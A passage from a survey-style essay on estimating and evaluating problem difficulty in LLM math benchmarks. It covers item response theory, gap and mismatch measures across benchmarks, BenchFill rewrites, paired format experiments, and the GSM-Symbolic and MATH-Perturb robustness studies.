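In practice, researchers start with the answers and use a program to find the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most probable. If the abilities are already known, the best-fitting difficulty of an item is the one at which the expected number of right answers equals the observed number. Suppose that each of the three models tries a new item once and one of them succeeds. At a difficulty of 1, the expected number is 0.12 + 0.27 + 0.73 = 1.12, which is slightly too high. At 1.24 it is 1.00, so the estimate is 1.24. If all three succeed or all three fail, no finite difficulty makes the expected and observed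 numbers equal. Most programs therefore assume in advance that difficulties follow a bell curve, which keeps the estimates for such items finite.

The share of failed attempts is a simpler measure of difficulty, but it can mislead when different models attempt different items. Suppose that only the weak and middling models try item 2, and only the strong one tries item 3. Item 2 will have a failure rate of about 81% and item 3 of about 73%, so item 2 will look harder although it is two units easier. IRT avoids this mistake because it accounts for the strength of the test-takers, provided that enough models and items overlap to put everyone on the same scale. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) takes the average error rate of a fixed group of models as the true difficulty of an item. That is reasonable within the group, but the error rates could not be compared with those from a second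 group.

If every model attempts every item equally often, however, the one-parameter IRT model ranks items in the same order as their failure rates and changes only the distances between them. An item that only the weak model solved gets the same difficulty, 1.24, as one that only the strong model solved. To take into account which models succeeded, researchers need the two-parameter version, which also gives each item a discrimination. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains discrimination as the steepness of the curve. On an item with high discrimination, a small rise in ability brings a large rise in the chance of success. A third parameter can account for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

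All these versions assume that, once a model's ability is known, its success on one item doesn't help predict its success on another. Two problems that need the same trick break this assumption, even if the model has no memory of earlier questions, because a model that has learned the trick will tend to solve both.

Measured difficulty also depends on test conditions, such as the limit on response length. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) describes three attempts by one small model to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, a problem from MATH. One attempt reached the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens (words or pieces of words), and another gave 353 after 3,032. The third was still testing small primes when it hit the 4,096-token limit. If a benchmark counts unfinished replies as wrong, problems that need long solutions will therefore look harder under a tight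 limit than under a generous one.

### What is hard for students and what is hard for models

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) estimates difficulty from people's answers for some datasets and from models' answers for others. The student-based part contains 3,975 problems from three American contests, the AMC, AIME and HMMT, whose organisers publish the percentage of students who solved each problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, a question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes has a difficulty of 0.134, and a problem about a 16 × 16 table in which no row or column contains more than four different integers has a difficulty of 0.784. The contests attract different students, and the percentages do not measure how strong those students were. Placing an AMC problem and an HMMT problem on one scale therefore requires an assumption about how much stronger the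 HMMT entrants are.

Ding and colleagues ranked GSM8K problems by difficulty using the answers of thousands of models on a public leaderboard. For each of 100 pairs of problems, they then asked five people which problem was harder and took the majority view. The ranking from the models' answers matched that view for 94% of the GSM8K pairs, but for only about 73% of the pairs in two other datasets, one of science questions and one of common-sense questions. Many participants found the pairs in those two datasets difficult to rank. At least among grade-school word problems, the ones that people consider hard also seem to be hard for a large group of models.

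But considering a problem hard is different from failing it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models with students who sat the same questions. The researchers fitted the one-parameter model to the answers of 21 models on 1,385 questions from SAT Math, part of an American college admission test. The questions are labelled easy, medium or hard based on trials with students. The rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students was 0.386, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Among the questions that were hard for students, 32.2% were solved by more than 90% of the models. Among those that were easy for students, only 1.3% were failed by most models, though later benchmarks have collected many more such questions.

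The correlation is probably low because 54.6% of the questions were each solved by over 90% of the models, so the order of more than half the set depends on a handful of failures. Answers from models can reveal difficulty only if a fair number of the models fail. The models on Ding and colleagues' leaderboard covered a much wider range of ability. Having only three labels does not explain the low correlation, since they would still allow a value of about 0.94 if they were equally common.

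The same mismatch appears outside mathematics. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and found that they usually did better on items that more people had solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human attempts had failed.

Having a model read a question and rate its difficulty would save much work. Li, Chen and colleagues also tried this, giving the models the correct answers along with the questions. On SAT Math, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.41 with student difficulty. GPT-5 answered 92% of the questions correctly, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.25, less than half that of the older GPT-4o. These results cast some doubt on the GPT-4o ratings in Omni-MATH, although GPT-4o was given examples with ratings there.

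A model may contain information about a problem's difficulty even if its replies do not show it. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tried to predict the difficulty labels in Easy2Hard-Bench from models' internal activity. The best correlation was 0.88 for contest problems, whose labels are based on students' answers, and 0.58 for GSM8K, whose labels are based on models' answers. The paper interprets this as evidence that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other models. However, the contest problems cover a far wider range of difficulty than GSM8K, and a wider range usually raises a correlation by itself.

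### Uneven spreads and gaps

Once every item has a difficulty, one can check how a benchmark's items are spread across the difficulty range. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats each item as a point on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Every item counts equally in the average, so a part of the scale with many items affects the score more than a part with few.

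The first of its two measures, the mismatch, is the distance between the benchmark's spread of difficulties and a target spread. If each item were an equal pile of sand, the mismatch would be the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one spread into the other (the 1-Wasserstein distance). The second measure, the maximum gap, is the longest stretch of the line without an item, including the stretches at the two ends.

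Four items with difficulties 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 have a maximum gap of 0.6, between the last two. If the target is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mismatch is the area between the diagonal and the step curve showing the share of items at or below each difficulty. The items divide the range into five stretches, whose areas add up to 0.005 + 0.010 + 0.025 + 0.1125 + 0.005 = 0.1575. Four points can never match a continuous spread exactly, so Sun and colleagues compare a benchmark with the same number of evenly spaced points, in this case 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The four items are 0.025, 0.175, 0.325 and 0.025 away from these points, and the average distance gives a mismatch of 0.1375.

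The mismatch matters because a model's lead can vary with difficulty. In the Omni-MATH results, GPT-4o beat NuminaMath 72B in the three easier tiers but scored 15.8% in the hardest, against NuminaMath's 21.1%. Over all problems, GPT-4o led by 2.0 points. If each tier had equal weight, its lead would shrink to 0.1 points, and NuminaMath would lead on a benchmark made up mostly of problems from the hardest tier.

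Sun and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. If one model's lead over another changes by at most 5 percentage points for each tenth of the difficulty scale, its lead on the benchmark differs from its lead under the target spread by at most 50 points times the mismatch. For a mismatch of 0.164, the limit is 8.2 points. A model that leads by more than this under the target spread must also lead on the benchmark, but a model with a smaller lead may fall behind.

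Their theorem about gaps concerns progress during training. Suppose a model improves only on items within a certain band of difficulty. If the band is no wider than the maximum gap, it may contain no items, in which case repeated runs cannot reveal the improvement. If the band is wider, it must contain at least one item, and enough runs will show the improvement.

Both measures use the even spread as a neutral default, and a further theorem gives this choice limited support. If nobody knows where on the scale two models differ, the even spread is the only target certain to preserve their average difference, calculated by giving equal weight to equal stretches of the scale. The theorem assumes this weighting and does not show that it is right. Sun and colleagues say that a builder with a particular use in mind should choose another target.

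### Results for 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues applied the two measures to 25 benchmarks, eight of them in mathematics. On 21 of the benchmarks, they had 12 models attempt every item. They chose the models by dividing a public leaderboard into ten tiers, taking one at random from each, and adding one from the top and one from the bottom. The models range in size from 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. Each made 32 attempts per problem on the AMC and AIME sets, eight on the other mathematics benchmarks and four on the rest. For the four benchmarks that test models as agents, they used published results of 15 to 66 models. They then fitted the one-parameter model and rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark from 0 for the easiest item to 1 for the hardest.

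| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Maximum gap | Sum of five largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (a sample of MATH) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| Minerva-Math | 272 | 0.122 | 0.031 | 0.149 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.142 |
| Gaokao 2023 (in English) | 385 | 0.088 | 0.055 | 0.183 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
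| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 |

MATH-500 has small gaps but an uneven spread, while AIME 2024 has a fairly even spread but large gaps. Of the 25 benchmarks, ten have a mismatch of at least 0.10 and eight have a gap of at least 0.10.

Some of the gaps arise because the benchmark has few questions. Thirty points placed at random on the line would leave a largest gap of about 0.13 on average, so the gap in AIME 2026 is no larger than chance would produce. With 500 random points, the largest gap would average about 0.014, and the gap in MATH-500 is four times that. Sun and colleagues reply that a gap matters whatever its cause, and that the largest gap in the typical benchmark they studied is almost four times that of a random set of the same size.

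They also tested whether evening out the spread makes a benchmark more reliable. For each mathematics benchmark, they kept a subset of items with a more even spread and compared that subset's ranking of the 12 models with the average ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while random subsets of the same size gave 0.895. Most of the improvement came from Minerva-Math, which rose from 0.601 to 0.790. Three benchmarks did not improve.

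### How much the scale depends on its makers' choices

Rescaling each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 makes both measures depend on its easiest and hardest items. In the four-item example, the difficulties 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 become 0, 0.125, 0.25 and 1, which raises the maximum gap from 0.6 to 0.75 and the mismatch from 0.1375 to about 0.219. Adding one problem far harder than the rest would move the others closer together. A difficulty of 0.5 in AIME 2024 is also not comparable to 0.5 in MATH-500.

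Sun and colleagues checked how much the measures vary with random error in the estimated difficulties. The standard deviation is about 0.011 for the mismatch and 0.017 to 0.041 for the maximum gap, depending on the benchmark. The large gaps exceed this error, but the difference of 0.06 between AIME 2024 and AIME 2026 may not mean much. The check also doesn't cover the effect of the choice of scale.

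The choice of models also matters. Sun and colleagues tested its effect by removing one of the 12 models at a time and estimating the difficulties again. The correlation with the original estimates never fell below 0.91 on any benchmark, and it stayed at about 0.99 or above for AIME 2024 and MATH-500, so no single model dominates the result. But a high correlation is to be expected when each comparison shares 11 of the 12 models, and the test doesn't show what a different dozen would produce. All 12 models can be downloaded by anyone. Three come from Alibaba, and three are versions of Meta's Llama or descend from it. Making 32 attempts per problem doesn't make up for the small number of models. As *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, repeated attempts reduce the noise in one model's result but don't add independent test-takers.

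A deeper objection is that mathematics involves several skills, and a single scale can measure only one. If the one-parameter model were exactly true, a stronger language model would have the better chance on every item, so no change in the mix of difficulties could reverse a ranking. Any improvement in a language model would also raise its chances at every level of difficulty, so it could not be confined to a gap between the benchmark's difficulty levels. The two problems that Sun and colleagues describe can therefore arise only where the one-parameter model is at least slightly wrong. It may still be a good enough approximation to sort items. On AIME 2024, for example, a weaker language model beat a stronger one in only 4% of the comparisons on single problems. But no single ability could produce the reversal between Grok 4 and GPT-5 on short answers and proofs, described earlier.

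Sun and colleagues compared their one-parameter model with richer ones. By a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, it beat the two-parameter model on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. The four exceptions are all in mathematics: AMC 2023, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Gaokao 2023. The researchers kept the one-parameter model there as well, because the two-parameter estimates had not converged. The instability was severe for Gaokao 2023 but fairly mild for AIME 2024. The comparison therefore gives some evidence that items in half of the mathematics benchmarks differ in more than difficulty.

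They also tried to fit statistical models with two or three separate abilities to the 15 smaller benchmarks, but nearly all of the fits failed to converge. This can happen merely because the abilities can swap places without changing the fit, and 12 language models are too few to tell several abilities apart anyway. The result justifies using a single ability scale with these data, but it doesn't show that one skill is enough to explain the answers.

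Other studies disagree about how many abilities are needed to explain models' answers. *Zipbench* (2026) reports that a single order of difficulty fits the answers of 20 models on each of four benchmarks. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) offers a possible explanation: all language models learn by predicting text from the internet, so one general ability may outweigh the rest. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), by contrast, notes that well-known IRT studies of benchmarks have assumed a single dimension, and tests whether the same features make items difficult in different parts of a benchmark. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) assumes that each model has several abilities. For a benchmark that mixes computation with proofs, it is safer to estimate difficulty separately for each question type.

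### Filling gaps with rewritten problems

Sun and colleagues also propose a remedy for gaps, called BenchFill, in which one language model rewrites existing problems until a version has the right difficulty. It works as follows:

1. The program finds the largest gap and takes its midpoint as the target difficulty.
2. It selects the four known items closest to the target.
3. A language model writes four new versions of each. It sees the original, the target and up to 16 other items from both sides of the target, with their difficulties.
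4. A second model, GPT-5.4, checks the answer to each new version and rejects those with errors.
5. The same 12 models attempt the remaining versions. The program estimates their difficulties while keeping the models' abilities fixed, so that old and new items share a scale.
6. The new versions join the pool of known items, and the process repeats from step 2 for up to eight rounds, or until one lies within 0.01 of the target.
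7. At least three human experts check the closest version before it enters the benchmark.

The researchers filled three gaps in each of eight benchmarks, which reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 32.67% on average. Placing three items exactly at the midpoints would have reduced it by 35.06%. A baseline that produced the same number of rewrites from randomly chosen items, without nearby examples or repeated rounds, reduced it by 17.52%. All 24 final items passed the human check. An earlier system, *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also uses IRT to train a model to rewrite problems, but only to make them harder. Its difficulty estimates come from 35 models, and Li, Xu and colleagues stress that these estimates measure what is hard for a model, not for a person.

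A smaller gap is useful only if the benchmark then detects progress it would otherwise have missed. To test this, Sun and colleagues gave three models extra training intended to improve them around one gap in an AIME set, and ran every problem 32 times before and after. They could not distinguish the gain from chance with the original 30 problems, but could for all three models after adding one BenchFill problem. Readers can work out from the published averages where the extra correct answers came from.

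| Benchmark and model | Net gain on the 30 original problems (960 attempts) | Gain on the added problem (32 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 1 | 23 |
| AIME 2025, Phi-4 | 10 | 27 |
| AIME 2026, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 32 |

Llama went from never solving the added problem to solving it every time, and hardly improved on anything else. This may be a real gain in a narrow band of difficulty, or the training may have taught the model how to solve that particular problem or a very similar one. Testing it on several new problems in the same gap, on different topics, would help to distinguish these explanations.

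The rewritten problems also tend to stay close to their originals. One AMC problem asks for how many integers n the square root of (log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3) is a real number. The BenchFill version replaces the 3 with a 1, which changes the answer from 901 to 91, but the same argument solves both. Another rewrite turns a puzzle with 6 black rooks on an 8 × 8 chessboard into one with 7 on a 9 × 9 board, which raises its difficulty from 0.864 to 0.886. Such items fill a place on the difficulty scale without requiring a new idea. They also make the assumption that items are independent less plausible, because a model that can solve the original will probably find the rewrite easier. Sun and colleagues have released a version of AMC 2023 expanded in this way from 40 problems to 80, which probably provide much less information than 80 unrelated problems would.

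## Experiments that rewrite the same problem

BenchFill rewrites problems to change their difficulty. Researchers also rewrite problems to change one other property, such as the question type or the numbers, while keeping the mathematics the same. If a model's score then falls, the changed property is the likely cause, provided that the rewriting changed nothing else.

### Comparing answers item by item

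Comparing a set of final-answer questions with a separate set of proofs confounds question type with problem difficulty, as in the results for Grok 4 and GPT-5. A paired design avoids most of this confounding by giving the same model two versions of every problem and comparing the results item by item. Because both versions come from the same problem, differences in difficulty between problems cancel out.

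For example, *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on two versions of the same 133 AIME problems. The model answered one version in free text and had to write its solutions to the other in JSON, a notation that puts each part of a reply in a labelled field so that a program can read it.

| | JSON right | JSON wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text right | 118 | 10 | 128 |
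| Free text wrong | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 121 | 12 | 133 |

Only the 13 problems whose result changed between versions help to decide which format is better. The other 120 had the same result in both. If the format made no difference, each of the 13 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Thirteen tosses give a split at least as uneven as the observed 10 to 3 about 9% of the time, so the drop from 96.2% to 91.0% may be due to chance.

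This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of emotional rewording, uses a quick approximation. If *a* items change from right to wrong and *b* from wrong to right, the test statistic is (a − b)²/(a + b). Here it is 49/13 = 3.77, just below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The two percentages alone are not enough for this test, because they would be the same if seven problems had changed from right to wrong and none the other way, a result that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. An average can also stay nearly the same while many individual results change. On 500 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, Opus 4.7 solved 41 only in free text and 40 only in JSON. Some of these 81 results would probably have changed even if Fan had asked the identical question twice, so a careful experiment also repeats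 the original version to measure how often results change when the question stays the same.

### Multiple choice and free response

A model can gain marks on a multiple-choice question without solving it. If it can answer a share K of the questions and guesses at random among m options on the rest, its average score is K + (1 − K)/m. With K = 40% and four options, that is 55%. Ruling out options can raise the score further. If the question is 17 × 24 and the options are 35, 407, 408 and 418, the last digit must be 8, which leaves two options and a 50% chance of guessing correctly without doing the full multiplication.

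In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared four formats of the same questions. They started from six multiple-choice benchmarks that cover many subjects besides mathematics. Language models rewrote the questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings in each format. The researchers counted a question as solved in a format if a model got at least two of the three wordings right. They kept 9,476 questions for training and 2,366 for testing.

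The table shows results for GLM4-9B, a small open model, before and after extra training. Both kinds of extra training used the same number of examples. In the mixed version, a random 30% of the questions appeared in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice.

| Share of questions solved | No extra training | Multiple choice only | Mixed formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7% | 53.2% | 51.6% |
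| True/false | 62.6% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Fill in the blank | 24.8% | 22.6% | 28.0% |
| Open question | 26.6% | 26.6% | 30.7% |
| All four formats | 12.1% | 12.1% | 17.0% |

Guessing could explain the whole gap between open and true/false questions before training. If the model knew 26.6% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 26.6 + 73.4/2 = 63.3% on true/false, close to the actual 62.6%. Guessing explains less of the multiple-choice score. A blind guesser with four options gets at least two of three wordings right only 15.6% of the time, which would bring the score to about 38%, not 47.7%. The rest could come from eliminating wrong options or recognising the right one. Guessing explains even less when there are more options, and the questions from one of the six benchmarks have ten.

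Guessing can't explain why the model solved so few questions in all four formats. Of those it solved as fill-in-the-blank, it failed about half in at least one other format. Faulty rewrites must have caused some of these failures, since human annotators judged that only 91.7% of a sample of rewrites kept the intended answer. The grading also changed with the format. A program scored most of the multiple-choice and true/false replies, while three language models voted on the others.

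Training on more multiple-choice questions raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not raise the share of questions solved in all four formats. Progress on a multiple-choice benchmark may therefore not carry over to other question types. Training on every question in all four formats raised that share to 19.6%, but used about twice as many examples. The larger GLM4-32B reached 26.0% without extra training.

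### Required output formats

A benchmark can also keep the question unchanged and prescribe the format of the answer. Fan tested this on four models, using problems that included 100 from GSM8K and 100 from level 5 of MATH, the hardest level. The free-text prompt was one short instruction to think step by step. The JSON prompt was about twenty times as long and asked for separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Fan added a third prompt that asked for the same information in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of the long instructions.

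On GSM8K, no format made a significant difference. On the hard MATH problems, the average accuracy over three runs was as follows.

| Model | Free text | JSON | Detailed prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% | 53.7% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from the limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, which 49% of its JSON replies hit. With a limit of 8,192, its JSON accuracy rose to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below free text. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it barely helped, so its loss of 28 points must have another cause. When Fan let GPT-4o-mini reason freely first and convert the solution to JSON afterwards, it recovered 87% of the loss.

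The amount of structure in the output format also matters. GPT-4o scored 58.7% with a light JSON format that included one field for reasoning, slightly more than in free text. It scored 17.0% with a format that had room only for the answer. The lack of reasoning probably caused the low score, since the light JSON format did not reduce accuracy.

Fan concludes that a format lowers scores only slightly when a model has capacity to spare. The results for Sonnet support this less firmly than they appear to in the table. In later runs of the long JSON test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while its results in the other formats stayed stable. Fan attributes the fall to a change in the company's servers, which is possible but can't be confirmed by the experiment. A reader who saw only the later runs would conclude that JSON lowers strong models' scores too.

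Benchmark builders are safest letting the model reason in free text and asking for a fixed format only at the end. Otherwise the score for a question type may partly measure how well the model can follow the format.

### Which question types can be converted

Most multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for conversion to other formats. Liu and colleagues started with 80,694 questions and had four language models judge which could work in every format. This step removed questions such as "Which of the following is false?", which make no sense without the options, and questions with answers like "all of the above". Only 30,669 passed, and 11,842 remained after rewriting and review. The results above therefore apply to the roughly one in seven questions that were easiest to convert.

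Mathematical question types vary in the same way.

| Conversion | When it works | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice to final answer | The question has one answer without its options | Guessing and elimination no longer help |
| Final answer to multiple choice | Almost always | The choice of wrong options affects the difficulty |
| Final answer to proof | Often: "Find x" becomes "Prove that x must be 5" | The question gives away the answer but requires a full argument |
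| Proof to final answer | The theorem contains a quantity that one could ask for | The score no longer depends on the argument |
| Proof to true/false | Almost always | A blind guess succeeds half the time |
| Proof to completing a proof | Someone can remove a step that has a clear replacement | The question supplies the plan of the proof |

A proof that there are infinitely many primes has no numerical answer. A benchmark builder could ask for a number that appears in the proof, but that would be a different question. Some proof problems are easy to turn into yes-or-no questions. The GHOSTS item about swapping neighbouring integers could ask whether an odd number of swaps can ever restore the order. A model that answers "no" would then earn full marks without having found the argument, which is the whole difficulty of the original. A lower score on the proof version would therefore reflect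 both the extra work that a proof requires and the model's response to the question type.

### New names and numbers

Experiments that change a problem's content use the same paired design. The best-known, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 test questions from GSM8K into templates. It replaced names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring one number to divide another. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 new questions. All versions of a question take the same steps to solve. The study tested 25 models on these questions, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

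Other versions add clauses that change the answer. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second clause then takes 25% off bills above $10, which reduces it to $18.

Another set, called NoOp, adds a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

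| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning, and suggested contamination as one explanation for the better scores on the original problems. The results on problems with two added clauses add little support, because extra steps make a problem harder for anyone.

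Some of the published results also look wrong. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same average and spread on the new questions, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. Four pairs of Gemma models match in the same way. Some entries are probably copies, which would leave fewer than 25 independent results in the table.

### Chance and larger numbers

The average over 100 original questions is much less precise than the average over 5,000 new ones. A model with a true success rate of 85% can easily score anywhere from 78% to 92% on 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for significance as if the original score were exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) and showed that the variation among the 50 sets of new questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had found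 striking, is no larger than chance would produce.

In a reply added to their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that understands a question should solve every version with new names, and one that doesn't should solve none. They therefore measure how often a model that solved the original also solves its variants, and report that Gemma2-9b did not reliably solve them. This item-by-item comparison is persuasive for changes of name, which don't change the arithmetic. However, like Xu and colleagues' reading of the UGMathBench scores, it counts every careless slip as a failure of reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that people very rarely make slips on such simple questions.

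*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the open models. Its statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one question do not count as 50 unrelated questions. The difference between originals and variants was significant for eight of the 20 models. If there were no real differences, 20 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive, so chance is unlikely to explain all eight. Scores on originals and variants may also differ for the other 12 models, because 100 originals are too few to detect a drop of a few points reliably.

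A more serious objection is that the variants may be harder. One template comes from a problem that asks how many bouncy balls a child has, given 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and 62 toys in all. The answer is 14. The template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the answer from between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in addition and used the results to estimate each model's chance of getting three such calculations right. In the ICLR Blogposts article, the estimate for Phi-3.5-mini is 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original numbers, a difference of 4.5 points. The model's whole drop on GSM-Symbolic is 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference is only 0.8 points, and the results for both models come from this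 one template.

Długosz and colleagues checked number size across the whole dataset. For each question, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in digits, which gives a rough measure of how many digits the model has to handle. The toy problem scores log 62 + log 31 + log 8 + log 9 = 5.1. A variant with 285 toys, 60 blocks, 50 animals and 40 rings scores 7.5. They found that the variants' numbers are larger overall, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. After they allowed for number size, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. That doesn't prove larger numbers caused the drop, since adding a related variable to an analysis also widens the margin of error.

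Długosz and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the prompt. They asked the eight models to write a short Python program instead of calculating the answer themselves. With the computer doing the arithmetic, number size no longer had a significant effect. One model, phi-2, did significantly worse on the variants when the worked examples were reworded in prose, but not when it wrote programs, so arithmetic probably caused the drop.

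Larger numbers do not explain every drop in score. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in the replies of Gemma2-9b-it and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem takes four calculations and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, this difference would lower the score by 0.989⁴ − 0.983⁴, or about 2.3 points. The model's score fell by 7.9 points. Długosz and colleagues likewise found that number size had little effect on the related gemma-2-9b. They attribute its drop to patterns learned in training. But the drop became insignificant when they reworded the worked examples, and they acknowledge that a general sensitivity to the form of the prompt could also explain it.

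### Irrelevant clauses and current models

The largest drops in GSM-Symbolic came from adding clauses that were meant to be irrelevant, so the interpretation of those drops depends on whether the clauses really were. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on new questions of this kind. The original NoOp questions had not been released, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Scores fell by about as much as in the original 2024 study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether a reasonable person might take each clause into account, and it rated only 117 clauses as irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, scores fell by at most two points, which was not significant.

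The clause "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls" passed. A remark that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers did not, as it could well change the total. The kiwi question may be ambiguous in a similar way. People rarely mention that some fruit is small unless it matters, so a model may reasonably treat the remark as relevant.

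The new test shows that ambiguity can produce a drop as large as the original one. It is weaker evidence that current models ignore distractions, because filtering with a language model may remove the very clauses that confuse language models. GPT-5.5 also rejected a remark about how much a bag held last season, which a careful reader would leave out of the calculation. A second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two models agreed only modestly, but the drop was insignificant with either selection. Human judges who had not seen the models' answers would be a better filter.

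Other rewording has a small effect, if any, on recent models. In *TEMPER*, emotional wording significantly lowered the GSM8K scores of 13 of 14 open models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 dropped by 1 to 3 points, which is not significant with 200 to 400 questions. Both models answered more than 94% of the original questions correctly, so few problems could reveal a difference. A paired experiment on current models needs harder problems or many more of them.

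### Edits that break the method

Changing the numbers in a problem usually leaves the solution method intact, so a model that has memorized the method can still succeed. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 level 5 problems from MATH in two ways, changing as few words as possible. A simple edit changes the answer but keeps the method, while a hard edit makes the original method fail.

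In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and ten of these give three consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three are chosen in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person must now be in the middle, which is true of a third of the orders, so the answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the edited problem wrong in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

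Huang and colleagues took 164 problems from the MATH training set and 115 from the test set. They tested 18 models without tools and reported the results for each set separately. Here are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Training part: original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Test part: original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
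| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 35.4% | 11.0% | 24.3% | 26.1% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% | 57.3% | 38.4% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 61.0% | 37.8% | 64.3% | 63.5% | 41.7% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 79.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 77.4% |

The split between training and test problems provides a control that GSM-Symbolic lacks. MetaMath solved 53 of the 164 training problems in their original form and 12 after a simple edit. On the 115 test problems, it went from 6 solved to 9. If simple edits made problems much harder, its test score should have fallen too. The most likely explanation is that MetaMath had memorised solutions to training problems. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern more weakly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell slightly more on the test problems than on the training problems, so its drop gives no such sign of memorisation.

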